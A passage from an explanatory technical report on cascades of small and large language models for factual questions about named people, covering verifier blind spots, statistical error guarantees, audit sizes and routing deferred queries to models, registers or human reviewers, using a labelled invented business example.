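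The gains were large in mathematics, where the test contains many versions of the same problems, but accuracy on factual questions rose by less than one percentage point. This difference is to be expected, because a worked solution can show a model how to solve the next problem, while knowing whether one surgeon kept her licence doesn't help it answer the same question about another. Stored answers would help when many people ask about the same surgeon, but they would also repeat any mistake the strong model had made about her.

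*Inference-Time Distillation* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to software agents. At each step, the small model, GPT-4.1 mini, was given stored examples of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 had handled similar steps, then proposed three actions. If they differed, Claude took over for that step. On simulated household tasks, the combination succeeded 96% of the time at two fifths of the cost of using Claude alone, which succeeded 89% of the time. On harder tasks involving email, calendars and other apps, the combination kept 79% of Claude's accuracy at less than a third of the cost. These figures exclude the cost of initially collecting the examples, which was $29.50 for the household tasks.

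Both methods avoid the damage that retraining did, but neither solves the problem of wrong answers that the small model gives confidently. In Wu and colleagues' system, these answers never reach the strong model, so the system stores no corrections for them.

### Checking facts with newer models

No one seems to have directly replicated the blind-spot study with 2026 models. The closest evidence on factual claims comes from *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested checkers that split a long answer into separate claims and label each one as supported or unsupported. The paper's false support rate is the share of unsupported claims that the checker accepts, so it is a blind-spot rate for single claims.

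| Checker | False support rate, VeriFastScore | False support rate, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 74% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 69% | 42% |
| Five earlier systems with search | 38–64% | 36–66% |
| EAVer, based on Qwen3-8B, with search | 42% | 36% |

Even Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than 40% of the unsupported claims on both tests. An unsupported claim may still be true, because evidence for it may exist somewhere nobody looked. But the invented blind-spot rate of 0.4 looks too low for a checker that works from memory, and GPT-4.1's 5% in mathematics is a poor guide to factual questions, where reasoning can't replace a missing fact.

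Access to sources clearly helped the small Qwen model, but only after Zheng and colleagues had trained it on about 1,400 examples of how to search and when to doubt a claim. The trained model made about three searches per answer, compared with 16 to 107 for the earlier systems. Searching takes time as well as money. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) puts the delay at a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds per claim.

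A checker can also have the right source and reach the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on 293 claims. In one condition, the model searched small collections of relevant evidence, and a single search found everything needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. It was still right on only 65% to 81% of the claims, depending on the dataset. When it checked the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, it found the right sentence and reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict.

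When the model had to search full collections, including about 20 million passages from Wikipedia, accuracy fell by another 17 to 29 percentage points. More elaborate search strategies didn't recover the loss. A stronger model than this small one would probably read the evidence better. But a business that wanted cheap checking would use a small model, and would have to test both whether the checker finds the register entry and whether it reads the entry correctly.

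Some checkers are too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker models, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a mathematics test, while a specialised checker accepted 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether software agents had completed their tasks. All 19, including GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first overall, wrote programs that were worse at accepting valid work than at rejecting faulty work.

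A checker that works from memory may also reject true statements because they are new. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models could spot made-up citations. Many models flagged far more genuine papers from 2024 and 2025 than from earlier years, although two Anthropic models with more recent training data did not. A checker could similarly reject a correct report that a regulator had suspended a surgeon last month. The system would then escalate the query to the strong model. This costs money but does no harm unless the strong model is out of date too.

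### Why more checkers help less than expected

Adding a second and third checker, and delivering only the answers that all three accept, reduces the number of errors that get through. If each checker misses 40% of errors and their mistakes are independent, all three would miss 6.4% (0.4³), or 384 of the 6,000 wrong answers. The actual number is probably higher, because an error that gets past one checker is likely to be convincing, which makes the next checker more likely to miss it too.

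Han's model accounts for this by giving each wrong answer its own probability α of getting past a check. The share that survives k checks is then the average of αᵏ over all wrong answers. Suppose that a fifth of the hypothetical small model's errors get past every checker, and that each of the others has a 25% chance of getting past any one check. The first checker still misses 40% of the errors, but later checkers catch far fewer than they would if the checks were independent.

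| Number of checkers (invented example) | Errors that get through if mistakes are independent | Errors that get through if a fifth fool every checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 960 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 384 | 1,275 |
| Any larger number | Falls towards 0 | Never below 1,200 |

Extra checkers also reject more right answers, so escalation costs keep rising even when adding more checkers brings little further benefit. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but experiments show that real models' errors do overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences were logically related, and found that their combined votes carried about as much information as two independent votes.

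Cheap and expensive models can make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared models that score essays and chatbot replies against fixed criteria. When Jev, a very cheap decision model, made its most confident errors, GPT-5.6 Luna and two similar language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with 50% if their errors had been independent. Cascades, which pass some cases from a decision model to a language model, saved money but beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Scoring an essay involves more opinion than checking a licence, so models may share fewer errors on factual questions.

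Han recommends a checker that differs from the small model, as do Rajput and colleagues. It could come from another company, for instance, or consult a source. The business should choose the checker by testing candidates on the small model's real errors, because errors planted in correct text may be much easier to spot.

*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, describes a useful form of this test. Each checker judges wrong answers from several models, including its own, without knowing which model wrote them. If a checker accepts wrong answers from every model at a similar rate, it is lenient, and stricter instructions may help. If it accepts its own errors more often than other models' errors, the business should not use it to check answers from the same model.

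## Proving an error rate before launch and auditing it afterwards

Suppose the invented business checks 100 of the small model's answers about people and finds no errors. A model that gets 2% of such answers wrong would still pass this test about 13% of the time. A statistical guarantee accounts for this luck by using the number of errors in a sample to set an upper limit on the true error rate, and by giving the probability that the limit is wrong.

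The limit applies to an average over many future queries. It can't show whether a particular answer about Maria Keller is right.

### Which errors a guarantee counts

The same errors can give different error rates, depending on which queries are counted. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model in a cascade accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two of those 10 wrong. Those two errors are 20% of the answers it accepts but only 2% of all queries.

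The gap is wider in the invented example. When the cascade escalates 8,000 of the 20,000 named-person queries, it still accepts 2,400 wrong answers from the small model each day.

| The 2,400 accepted errors as a share of (invented example) | Error rate |
|---|---|
| The 12,000 answers about people accepted from the small model | 20% |
| All 20,000 named-person queries | 12% |
| All 1,000,000 queries | 0.24% |

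A seller could truthfully advertise the last figure, but the first applies to a user who gets the small model's answer about a surgeon. All three rates also exclude the strong model's 1,200 wrong answers. With those included, 18% of the answers about people are wrong.

### Choosing a threshold with an exact binomial bound

One method uses a formula that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The business first collects a calibration sample, which is a random set of real queries with independently checked answers. For each candidate threshold, it counts the n answers that score high enough for the system to accept and the k errors among them. It then finds the error rate p at which a sample this good would turn up only 5% of the time:

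chance of k or fewer errors in n answers, if the true error rate is p = 0.05

This p is the upper bound. If the true error rate were any higher, the chance of seeing so few errors in the sample would be less than one in 20. The business picks the lowest threshold whose bound is within its error limit, because that threshold lets the small model answer the most queries.

Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the business has to correct for the number it tries. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of thresholds tried. The table applies this correction to an invented sample of 1,000 named-person queries.

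| Threshold (invented example) | Answers accepted | Wrong | Measured error rate | Bound for one threshold | Bound after trying 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 250 | 10 | 4% | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| Loose | 600 | 120 | 20% | 23% | 25% |

With a limit of 10%, the business could use the strict threshold. With a limit of 5%, it could use neither threshold, even though the strict one's measured error rate was 4%.

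*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no correction. The business chooses a threshold using one part of its data and calculates the bound on a separate part. If it split the 1,000 queries in half, the strict threshold would accept about 125 answers in the second half, five of them wrong, which gives a bound of 8.2%. In this example, the two approaches give about the same bound.

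The bound can also cover a whole cascade. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves that it still holds when a system sends queries down different paths, as long as the thresholds are fixed in advance. The invented business could therefore count every wrong answer it delivers, whichever model wrote it. With 180 errors in 1,000 answers, the bound would be about 20.1%, so the cascade would narrowly fail a 20% limit.

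### Few small models qualify

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, applied the binomial method to eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models gave an answer and a numerical confidence for multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Shen used 200 questions from each benchmark for calibration and the rest for testing.

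With an error limit of 20%, only three of the 22 pairs of model and benchmark qualified.

| Model and benchmark | Share of test questions answered without deferring | Wrong answers among those |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No pair qualified at a 10% error rate, partly because stated confidence was a weak signal, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66. The small calibration samples were another reason. Qwen2.5-14B's error rate stayed below 10% on the ARC test questions, but 200 calibration questions were too few to prove this in advance. At an error rate of 8.1%, the proof would need roughly 700 questions even for a single fixed threshold.

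Chance probably affected the 20% results too. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the ARC test questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 87.9% correctly, but only Qwen qualified. The bound depends only on the calibration results and the number of thresholds tried, so Gemma must have had either an unlucky calibration sample or more thresholds tried.

These models are small and older, so a current model would probably qualify more often on school science. But the invented small model gets 30% of questions about people wrong, which is closer to the error rates of the pairs that failed.

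### A telecom cascade that ends with a person

Hou, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems*, built a cascade to answer multiple-choice questions about telecommunications, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a 7-billion-parameter model and a human expert. Each model had to pass two tests before the system accepted its answer. The first measured the model's knowledge of the subject by how much the answers from several versions of the model or the prompt disagreed. The second measured the model's confidence in its answer. If the small model failed the first test, the question went to the larger model, but if it failed only the second, the question went straight to the expert.

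Hou and colleagues wanted at most 30% of the system's answers to differ from the expert's, with 95% confidence, and had 100 calibration questions. They considered 500 pairs of thresholds, which would normally require a large correction for multiple testing. To avoid this, they took five settings of the knowledge test and, for each, started with the strictest confidence threshold and loosened it until a pair failed. Because they had fixed the order beforehand, they only had to correct for five sequences.

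Ordinary tuning picks the cheapest thresholds that meet the error limit on the calibration questions. Over 200 repetitions, it exceeded the limit too often, while the sequential method stayed within it. With only 10 calibration questions, the tuned system's error rate reached 40%. With more than 200 calibration questions, ordinary tuning also met the limit.

The guarantee made the system conservative. Hou and colleagues used a cruder formula than the exact binomial bound. At their settings, a pair of thresholds passed only if the system made at most 14 errors on the 100 questions, whereas the exact bound would have allowed 19. When they set the error limit below the larger model's error rate of about 30%, most queries went to the expert.

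Their savings are weak evidence of what other businesses would save. They priced an expert's answer at 10 units and the larger model's at 7, whereas the invented business pays 20 cents for a person's answer and 2 cents for its strong model's. They also assumed the expert was always right.

### Accepting an answer when no other is plausible

Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single confidence score. Dou and colleagues accept the small model's answer only if the set contains just one answer.

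Suppose Maria Keller's licence could be active, suspended, revoked or expired. The system samples 16 answers from the small model, of which 12 are "revoked", three are "active" and one is "suspended". Each option's score is 1 minus its share of the answers, so a low score means the model gave that answer often. The scores are 0.25 for revoked, 0.81 for active, 0.94 for suspended and 1 for expired.

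The business sets a cutoff using questions with known answers. If it has 199 of them, it records the score of the correct answer to each and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. To make the set contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, it uses the 180th score as the cutoff. In general, with n questions and an allowed miss rate of α, the cutoff is the score in position

(1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

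This works because, if the new question resembles the other 199, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it lands at or below the 180th place at least 90% of the time.

With a cutoff of 0.50, only "revoked" remains for Keller, so the system accepts it. Raising the cutoff to 0.85 keeps "active" as well, so the system escalates. Lowering α raises the cutoff, so more answers remain and the system escalates more queries. If Keller's licence is active, the 0.50 cutoff would lead to a false accusation. The guarantee permits this because it allows a limited share of errors, including ones the model makes with full confidence.

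In a cascade of two models, either model's set of candidate answers can miss the right one. Dou and colleagues therefore prove only that at most 2α of all queries end with the system accepting a wrong answer because it was the only one in the set. At α = 0.10 that limit is 20% of queries, and the share of wrong answers among those accepted can be higher. If the second model's set also contains several answers, the system returns the most frequent one without any guarantee.

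They tested the method with pairs of models from four families on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks. At α = 0.10, the final set missed the right answer more than 12% of the time in seven of the 72 combinations. The worst rate was 13.8%, well within the proven limit of 20%. But on five benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, none of the four small models ever produced a set with only one answer, so the cascade escalated every query and cost more than the larger model alone.

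The method was more accurate than the best of several simpler deferral rules in 49 of the 72 combinations. Dou and colleagues gave both the method and the simpler rules the settings that did best on the test questions, which a business can't do before launch.

The 16 replies are expensive too. For the invented business, they would cost $320 a day on named-person queries, before any escalation, compared with $400 for sending all those queries to the strong model. The method also needs a short list of possible answers, so it can't handle a biography without a further step that groups answers by meaning.

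### A guarantee for each stage

The newest method, from Sun and colleagues, gives each model in the cascade its own share of the error limit. They used separate data to design candidate thresholds, choose among them and test the choice. If a model makes m accepted errors on n test queries, it passes when

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ its share of the limit

If any model fails, the business doesn't launch the cascade. Testing each model shows which one caused the failure, but the error limits were loose. With three models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and about 1,000 test questions per benchmark, the smallest limits that passed were 30% on school mathematics, 35% on exam questions and 40% on a test of common sense.

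A cascade can also pass and still be a poor choice. In the main comparison, at a limit of 45%, the middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the certified cascade on all three benchmarks.

The formula gives a weaker guarantee than the binomial bound. It limits the error rate on average over all the test samples the business might have drawn, while the binomial bound holds for at least 95% of those samples. For a limit of 1%, the formula requires 99 answers without an error. A model with a true error rate of exactly 1% would pass that test 37% of the time.

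The conformal cascade in *RouteNLP* (2026) was designed to accept poor answers on at most 5% of queries. The measured rate was 4.2%, but with 500 samples, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2.5% to 6.6%.

### When new queries differ from the calibration data

All these guarantees assume that new queries resemble the calibration data. The binomial bound requires both to be independent draws from the same source. Conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new queries is equally likely.

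Shen tested what happens when this assumption fails by choosing thresholds on ARC and applying them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the questions and got about half of those wrong. Recalibrating the scores on TruthfulQA reduced Gemma 3 12B's overshoot from 12.6 points to 0.9, but Llama's stayed near 30 because its confidence scores were hardly different for right and wrong answers. A threshold that works on general traffic could fail just as badly on questions about people.

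The guarantee can fail even when the questions and the model stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) reports tests of eight small models under 12 combinations of temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens, and quantization, which stores parameters less precisely to save memory. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, answer sets contained the correct answer 90% of the time when they were calibrated under the settings the model ran with, but only 64% of the time on average, and 51% in the worst case, when they were calibrated under other settings.

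The damage was much smaller on some other benchmarks, and some mismatches made the sets too cautious. A business can't predict which effect a mismatch will have. Quantization is a common way to cut inference costs, so an engineer who quantizes the small model could invalidate its guarantee without changing the deferral rule.

Hou and colleagues offer a correction for a known amount of change. The business finds the largest difference between the old and new data in how often any kind of case occurs, and subtracts it from its error limit. Even a small change can use up a strict limit. If named-person queries rose from 2% to 4% of traffic, the business would have to subtract at least 2 percentage points, so it could no longer guarantee a 1% error rate across all traffic.

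The checked answers may also not be independent. After a scandal, thousands of users may ask about the same surgeon. If a business checks 300 answers and 200 are about her, it learns a lot about its error rate on questions about her and little about its error rate on everyone else. Limiting the number of checked answers about each person helps, but the error rate is then an average over people instead of queries, and the business should report which average it used.

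### A separate guarantee for questions about people

Queries about named people make up only 2% of the invented traffic, so a guarantee that at most 1% of all queries end in an accepted wrong answer could still hold even if half of the answers about people were wrong.

Studies of generated biographies have found the same problem across groups of people. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They removed low-confidence claims so that, with a chosen probability, at most three false claims remained in each biography. With one cutoff for everyone, the share of biographies with more than three false claims varied with how often people viewed the person's Wikipedia page. Setting a separate guarantee for each popularity group fixed this but removed more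 of the text about little-known people.

Cherian and colleagues' guarantee allows three false claims because their confidence scores were too weak to support a useful guarantee of none. It therefore offers little protection against a single false accusation.

Liu and Wu (2024) also studied biographies in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, and found that guarantees that held over the whole dataset failed within groups, such as men and women. Methods that account for several overlapping groups at once gave better results, which matters because the same person can belong to several groups, such as women, surgeons and people who are almost unknown.

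Each class needs enough calibration data of its own. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of predictions about Alzheimer's disease, found that separate guarantees also fell short when a group was small. In the invented traffic, a random sample of 1,000 queries would include roughly 20 about people. To include the right answer 99% of the time, conformal prediction would need the 21st-lowest score, but there would be only 20. If the business used the highest score instead, it could count on including the right answer only 20/21 of the time, or about 95%. The safe choice is to escalate every query about people until the business has at least 99 examples.

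The business must also define the class before it sees the results, and the system must be able to recognise queries in that class during use. If a detector finds 90% of named-person queries, the guarantee covers only that 90%. If the business wants 95% confidence that the guarantees for several classes all hold, it has to divide the 5% chance of error among them.

### How many answers to audit

Suppose the business wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the small model's accepted answers about people are wrong. If an audit finds no errors, the binomial formula reduces to

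0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 299, so the business has to check 299 answers and find no errors. It can allow an error or two if it plans a larger audit.

| Errors allowed | Answers about people to check | Random answers from all traffic needed to find that many | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 15,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | about 23,700 | 76% |
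| 2 | 628 | 31,400 | 87% |

The third column assumes that the system accepts every answer about a person. If it accepts only 60% of them, finding 299 accepted ones takes about 25,000 random answers. The audit should therefore sample answers about people directly. At 20 cents each, checking 299 answers against a register costs about $60, while checking 15,000 would cost $3,000.

The last column shows that a system has to be much better than its limit to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass the 299-answer audit only 22% of the time. The business also has to fix the size of the audit in advance, because if it repeated the test with new samples until one passed, a system with a true error rate of 1% would have a 23% chance of passing within five attempts.

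The hypothetical small model would almost certainly fail this audit. Even in the most confident quarter of its answers about people, 4% are wrong, so it would get 299 right in a row about once in 200,000 audits. The strong model is wrong on 10% of these queries, so it would pass even less often, and choosing a different audit would not make either model's answers accurate enough.

A 1% limit isn't especially strict either. If the system accepted 12,000 answers about people a day, it could deliver up to 120 wrong ones each day and still meet the limit. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 answers without an error.

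### Auditing after launch

The people who grade the audited answers must work independently of the system's own checker, and they shouldn't see the confidence score or the model's name.

Graders may need more than one reference source. In a test for *FActScore* (2023), a method of grading biographies claim by claim, researchers checked 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support and found support for three elsewhere on the web. Counting such claims as errors could make a good system fail. Graders who miss errors could also let a bad system pass. For example, if they overlook 30% of false answers, finding no errors in 299 answers shows only that the error rate is below about 1.4%. The business can measure how many errors graders miss by mixing in answers it knows are false.

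The audit should include extra answers with high confidence scores, because users receive those even under a strict threshold. The results then need to be weighted by group size. Suppose the invented business audits 200 of the 5,000 most confident answers and 100 of the other 7,000 that the system accepts. It finds 8 errors in the first group and 31 in the second. Pooling the two samples gives 39 errors in 300 answers, or 13%. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's real size gives about 20%, which is the true rate in this example. The binomial bound doesn't apply to this weighted figure, so the business should calculate a separate bound for each group.

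The business needs to test the system again before releasing any change to the model, prompt, temperature, quantization, search source or threshold. It can reuse its audit questions if nobody has tuned the new version on them, but it has to grade the new answers. It should also repeat the audit when the system hasn't changed, because users ask about different people over time and regulators suspend and restore licences.

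The business also needs to decide in advance which result will make it revert. Suppose a later version of its system has passed the 1% audit, and the business now checks 300 accepted answers about people each week. It could revert whenever it finds seven or more errors. If the true error rate were still 1%, this would happen in about 3% of weeks. If the rate had risen to 5%, the first weekly audit would almost certainly catch it. If it had only doubled to 2%, each audit would have a 39% chance of catching it, so the problem could easily last several weeks. A lower threshold would catch it sooner but cause more false alarms.

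Reverting on a false alarm costs the invented business an extra $220 a day if it means sending every named-person query to the strong model, so the business can afford to revert first and investigate afterwards. It should also revert first after a single confirmed false accusation if the cause could affect other people, because that error counts no more than a wrong graduation year in a weekly total.

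## Deciding where a deferred query goes: a stronger model, a source, a person or no answer

A deferred question about Maria Keller's licence can go to a stronger model, a source such as a medical register, or a person, or it can be left unanswered.

In the invented example, the small model is unsure about 8,000 of the day's 20,000 named-person queries. The table shows what happens if all 8,000 go to a single destination. In this example, looking up a record costs 3 cents per query, finds something usable for three quarters of the queries and produces a wrong answer to 5% of those. A person costs 20 cents per query and gets 2% wrong.

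| Destination (invented example) | Cost per day | Delay | Wrong answers | Left unanswered | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | $160 | Seconds | 1,200 | 0 | People it describes wrongly |
| Source | $240 | Seconds | 300 | 2,000 | Users who ask about people with no usable record |
| Person | $1,600 | Minutes to hours | 160 | 0 | Reviewers, and users who wait |
| No answer | $0 | None | 0 | 8,000 | Users, who have to look elsewhere |

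Sending deferred queries to people instead of the strong model prevents 1,040 errors for an extra $1,440, or about $1.40 each. That is too much if an error does $1 of harm, but very little if the error is a false accusation that does $100 of harm. The choice of destination doesn't affect the 2,400 wrong answers that the small model gives confidently, because the system never defers those queries.

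### When both models lack the fact

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

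A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but nothing else about a person predicts their birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove a rough lower limit on errors about facts like birthdays in a simplified setting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The limit doesn't depend on the model's size, although later training can teach the model to decline to answer.

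A strong model may therefore know about a surgeon who appears on a dozen web pages, but not about a licensing decision recorded only in a regulator's database. In that case, escalating the query costs 20 times as much and only gets another guess. The strong model may also often guess when it doesn't know the answer. Live in the Future, a commentary site, reports that GPT-5.5 set a record in April 2026 with 57% accuracy on Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, but that it gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the remaining questions, or more than a third of all the questions.

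### Looking the answer up

A source can supply a fact that both models lack, if the system finds the right page and reads it correctly. Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI-written search summaries, called AI Overviews, for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the test used 4,326 searches from SimpleQA. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

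Over the same months, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. According to the New York Times article, republished in the Miami Herald, this makes the summaries hard to check.

GPT-5 judged whether each summary gave the known answer, and Oumi's own model checked every claim against the passages that Google cited. Only 39% of the Gemini 3 summaries were both right and fully supported, although the cited passages supported 67% of claims. A single unsupported side remark keeps a summary from counting as fully supported. The test may overstate the problem, because Oumi compared claims with the cited passages rather than the whole pages, which might contain the missing support.

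Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". The company objects that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replies that Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google made. The Decoder adds that SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model had failed, that the AI judges can make mistakes, and that identical searches can produce different summaries seconds apart.

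Google is probably right that ordinary searches have a lower error rate. But its objection is a weaker explanation for the fall in support, since both rounds drew on the same questions. The Decoder points out that the study didn't test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

For questions about people, a lookup can go wrong in three ways:

- **It finds the wrong person.** A search for "Dr Keller" may return another Keller's disciplinary record. The system should match a second detail, such as the hospital or registration number, before it uses the page.
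- **It finds an unreliable page.** Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common of the 5,380 sources in Oumi's test. For the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum, the summary relied on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information, and gave the wrong year. For a question about a licence, the business can restrict the search to regulators' registers.
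- **It finds the right page and misreports it.** Google found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but its summary claimed that there was no record of his induction. A business can avoid this by showing the register entry itself, with the date of the search, instead of having a model summarise it.

If a register search doesn't find Keller, the system must not report that she has no licence, because she may practise under another name or in another country. It also should not answer from the small model's memory. Kalai and colleagues point out that training a model for accuracy still rewards guessing when a search fails.

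### Handing the question to a person

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, designed a cascade with a person as its last tier. They tested it with Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about school science and medicine. After the small model answers, the system asks a model whether the answer is right and records the probability that model gives to "yes" rather than "no". It uses 100 checked questions to convert this probability into a calibrated confidence and a measure of how uncertain that confidence is. The system sends the question to the larger model if confidence is low, and to the person if uncertainty is high after either model's answer.

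On the easier science questions, having the larger model judge the small one's answers gained more than twice as much accuracy per unit of extra cost as switching to the larger model. On the two medical tests, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

The system also adjusts its thresholds as it runs. Each time it refers a question to the person, it learns the right answer and changes the thresholds to reduce

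share of queries answered wrongly + λ₁ × average cost + λ₂ × share of queries sent to a person

Fanconi and van der Schaar set λ₂ at 0.1, so ten referrals count as much as one error. At the invented business's 20 cents per review, an error would then count as $2 of harm. Over 1,000 simulated questions, the cascade had a lower total penalty on three of the four tests than either model used alone with the option to refer questions. On MedQA, which uses questions from US medical licensing exams, the result was unclear, probably because the confidence scores were poor.

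The person in this simulation always gave the right answer. The system also learned only from questions it had referred, so it never learned from its confident errors. A business that uses this method should also send reviewers a random sample of the accepted answers.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review different models need. Sixteen AI systems read patient records and answered audit questions, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold went to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

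c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds on 375 cases and tested them on another 375.

| System | Right without any review | Cases sent to review for a 76% target | Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it still qualifies |
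|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 89% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold met the target except one that sent every case to review.

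However, no clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so no system could exceed 90% reliability. Once the target reached 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review, largely because of how the study was set up. Its thresholds included a 5-point safety margin, so a target of 85% required an estimated reliability of 90%, the most that review could deliver. Reviewers might also be right less than 90% of the time on the cases they receive, because these tend to be the hard ones.

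If the invented business's reviewers were 90% accurate, they would be no better overall on named-person queries than its strong model, and they cost ten times as much. The business therefore has to test its reviewers, as it does its graders, before relying on them. It should give them the question and the register but not the small model's answer, because a reviewer in a hurry may approve a fluent reply without checking it.

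Reviewers' time is limited as well. If each check takes a minute, 8,000 queries a day take 133 hours, enough to occupy about 17 people on eight-hour shifts without a break. If the business employs 15, the queue grows by 800 queries a day, and managers will be tempted to shorten the checks. Users may not expect a stranger to read their questions, so the system should tell them before it passes a question to a reviewer.

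Reserving people for accusations makes more sense. Suppose that 1,000 of the invented business's daily queries contain an accusation. Sending all of them to reviewers, whatever the small model's score, takes two or three people and costs $200 a day. The strong model would get about 100 of them wrong, and the reviewers about 20. Routing by topic also catches errors that the small model would have made with high confidence.

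### Declining before the strong model runs

If the strong model is likely to fail too, the system can save money by declining to answer right away. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) gave the small model two thresholds. The system delivers the small model's answer if it scores above the upper threshold, escalates the query if the score falls between the two, and abstains if the score falls below the lower one. With thresholds of 0.30 and 0.80, the system would escalate the query about Keller if the answer scored 0.62 and abstain if it scored 0.20.

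Compared with cascades in which only the last model could abstain, early abstention cut costs by an average of 13.0% across 16 pairs of models and six benchmarks. The average error rate fell by 5.0% in relative terms, from 13.7% to 13.0%, while the share of unanswered questions rose by 4.1 percentage points. The systems therefore left about six more questions unanswered for each error they avoided.

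Zellinger and colleagues also combined errors, cost and abstentions into a single penalty and averaged it over many possible weights. Early abstention lowered this penalty by 2.2% overall but raised it by 2.0% on TriviaQA, the benchmark closest to questions about people. With GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, the increase on TriviaQA was 17%. One likely reason is that a larger model can often supply a fact that the small one can't, so abstaining early prevents a good answer.

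The same would happen with the invented business's questions about moderately well-known people, where the small model is wrong 37.5% of the time and the strong one 7.5%. Declining 1,000 of the business's deferred queries early would save $20 but lose about 850 right answers. Declining early is better suited to questions that no model could answer from memory.

### Why models guess

A model that declines to answer when it lacks the answer would make much of this deferral system unnecessary. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes models' guessing to the way developers grade them. Most tests count only right answers, so a model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that declines to answer has none. OpenAI compares two of its small models on SimpleQA.

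| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of the questions it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
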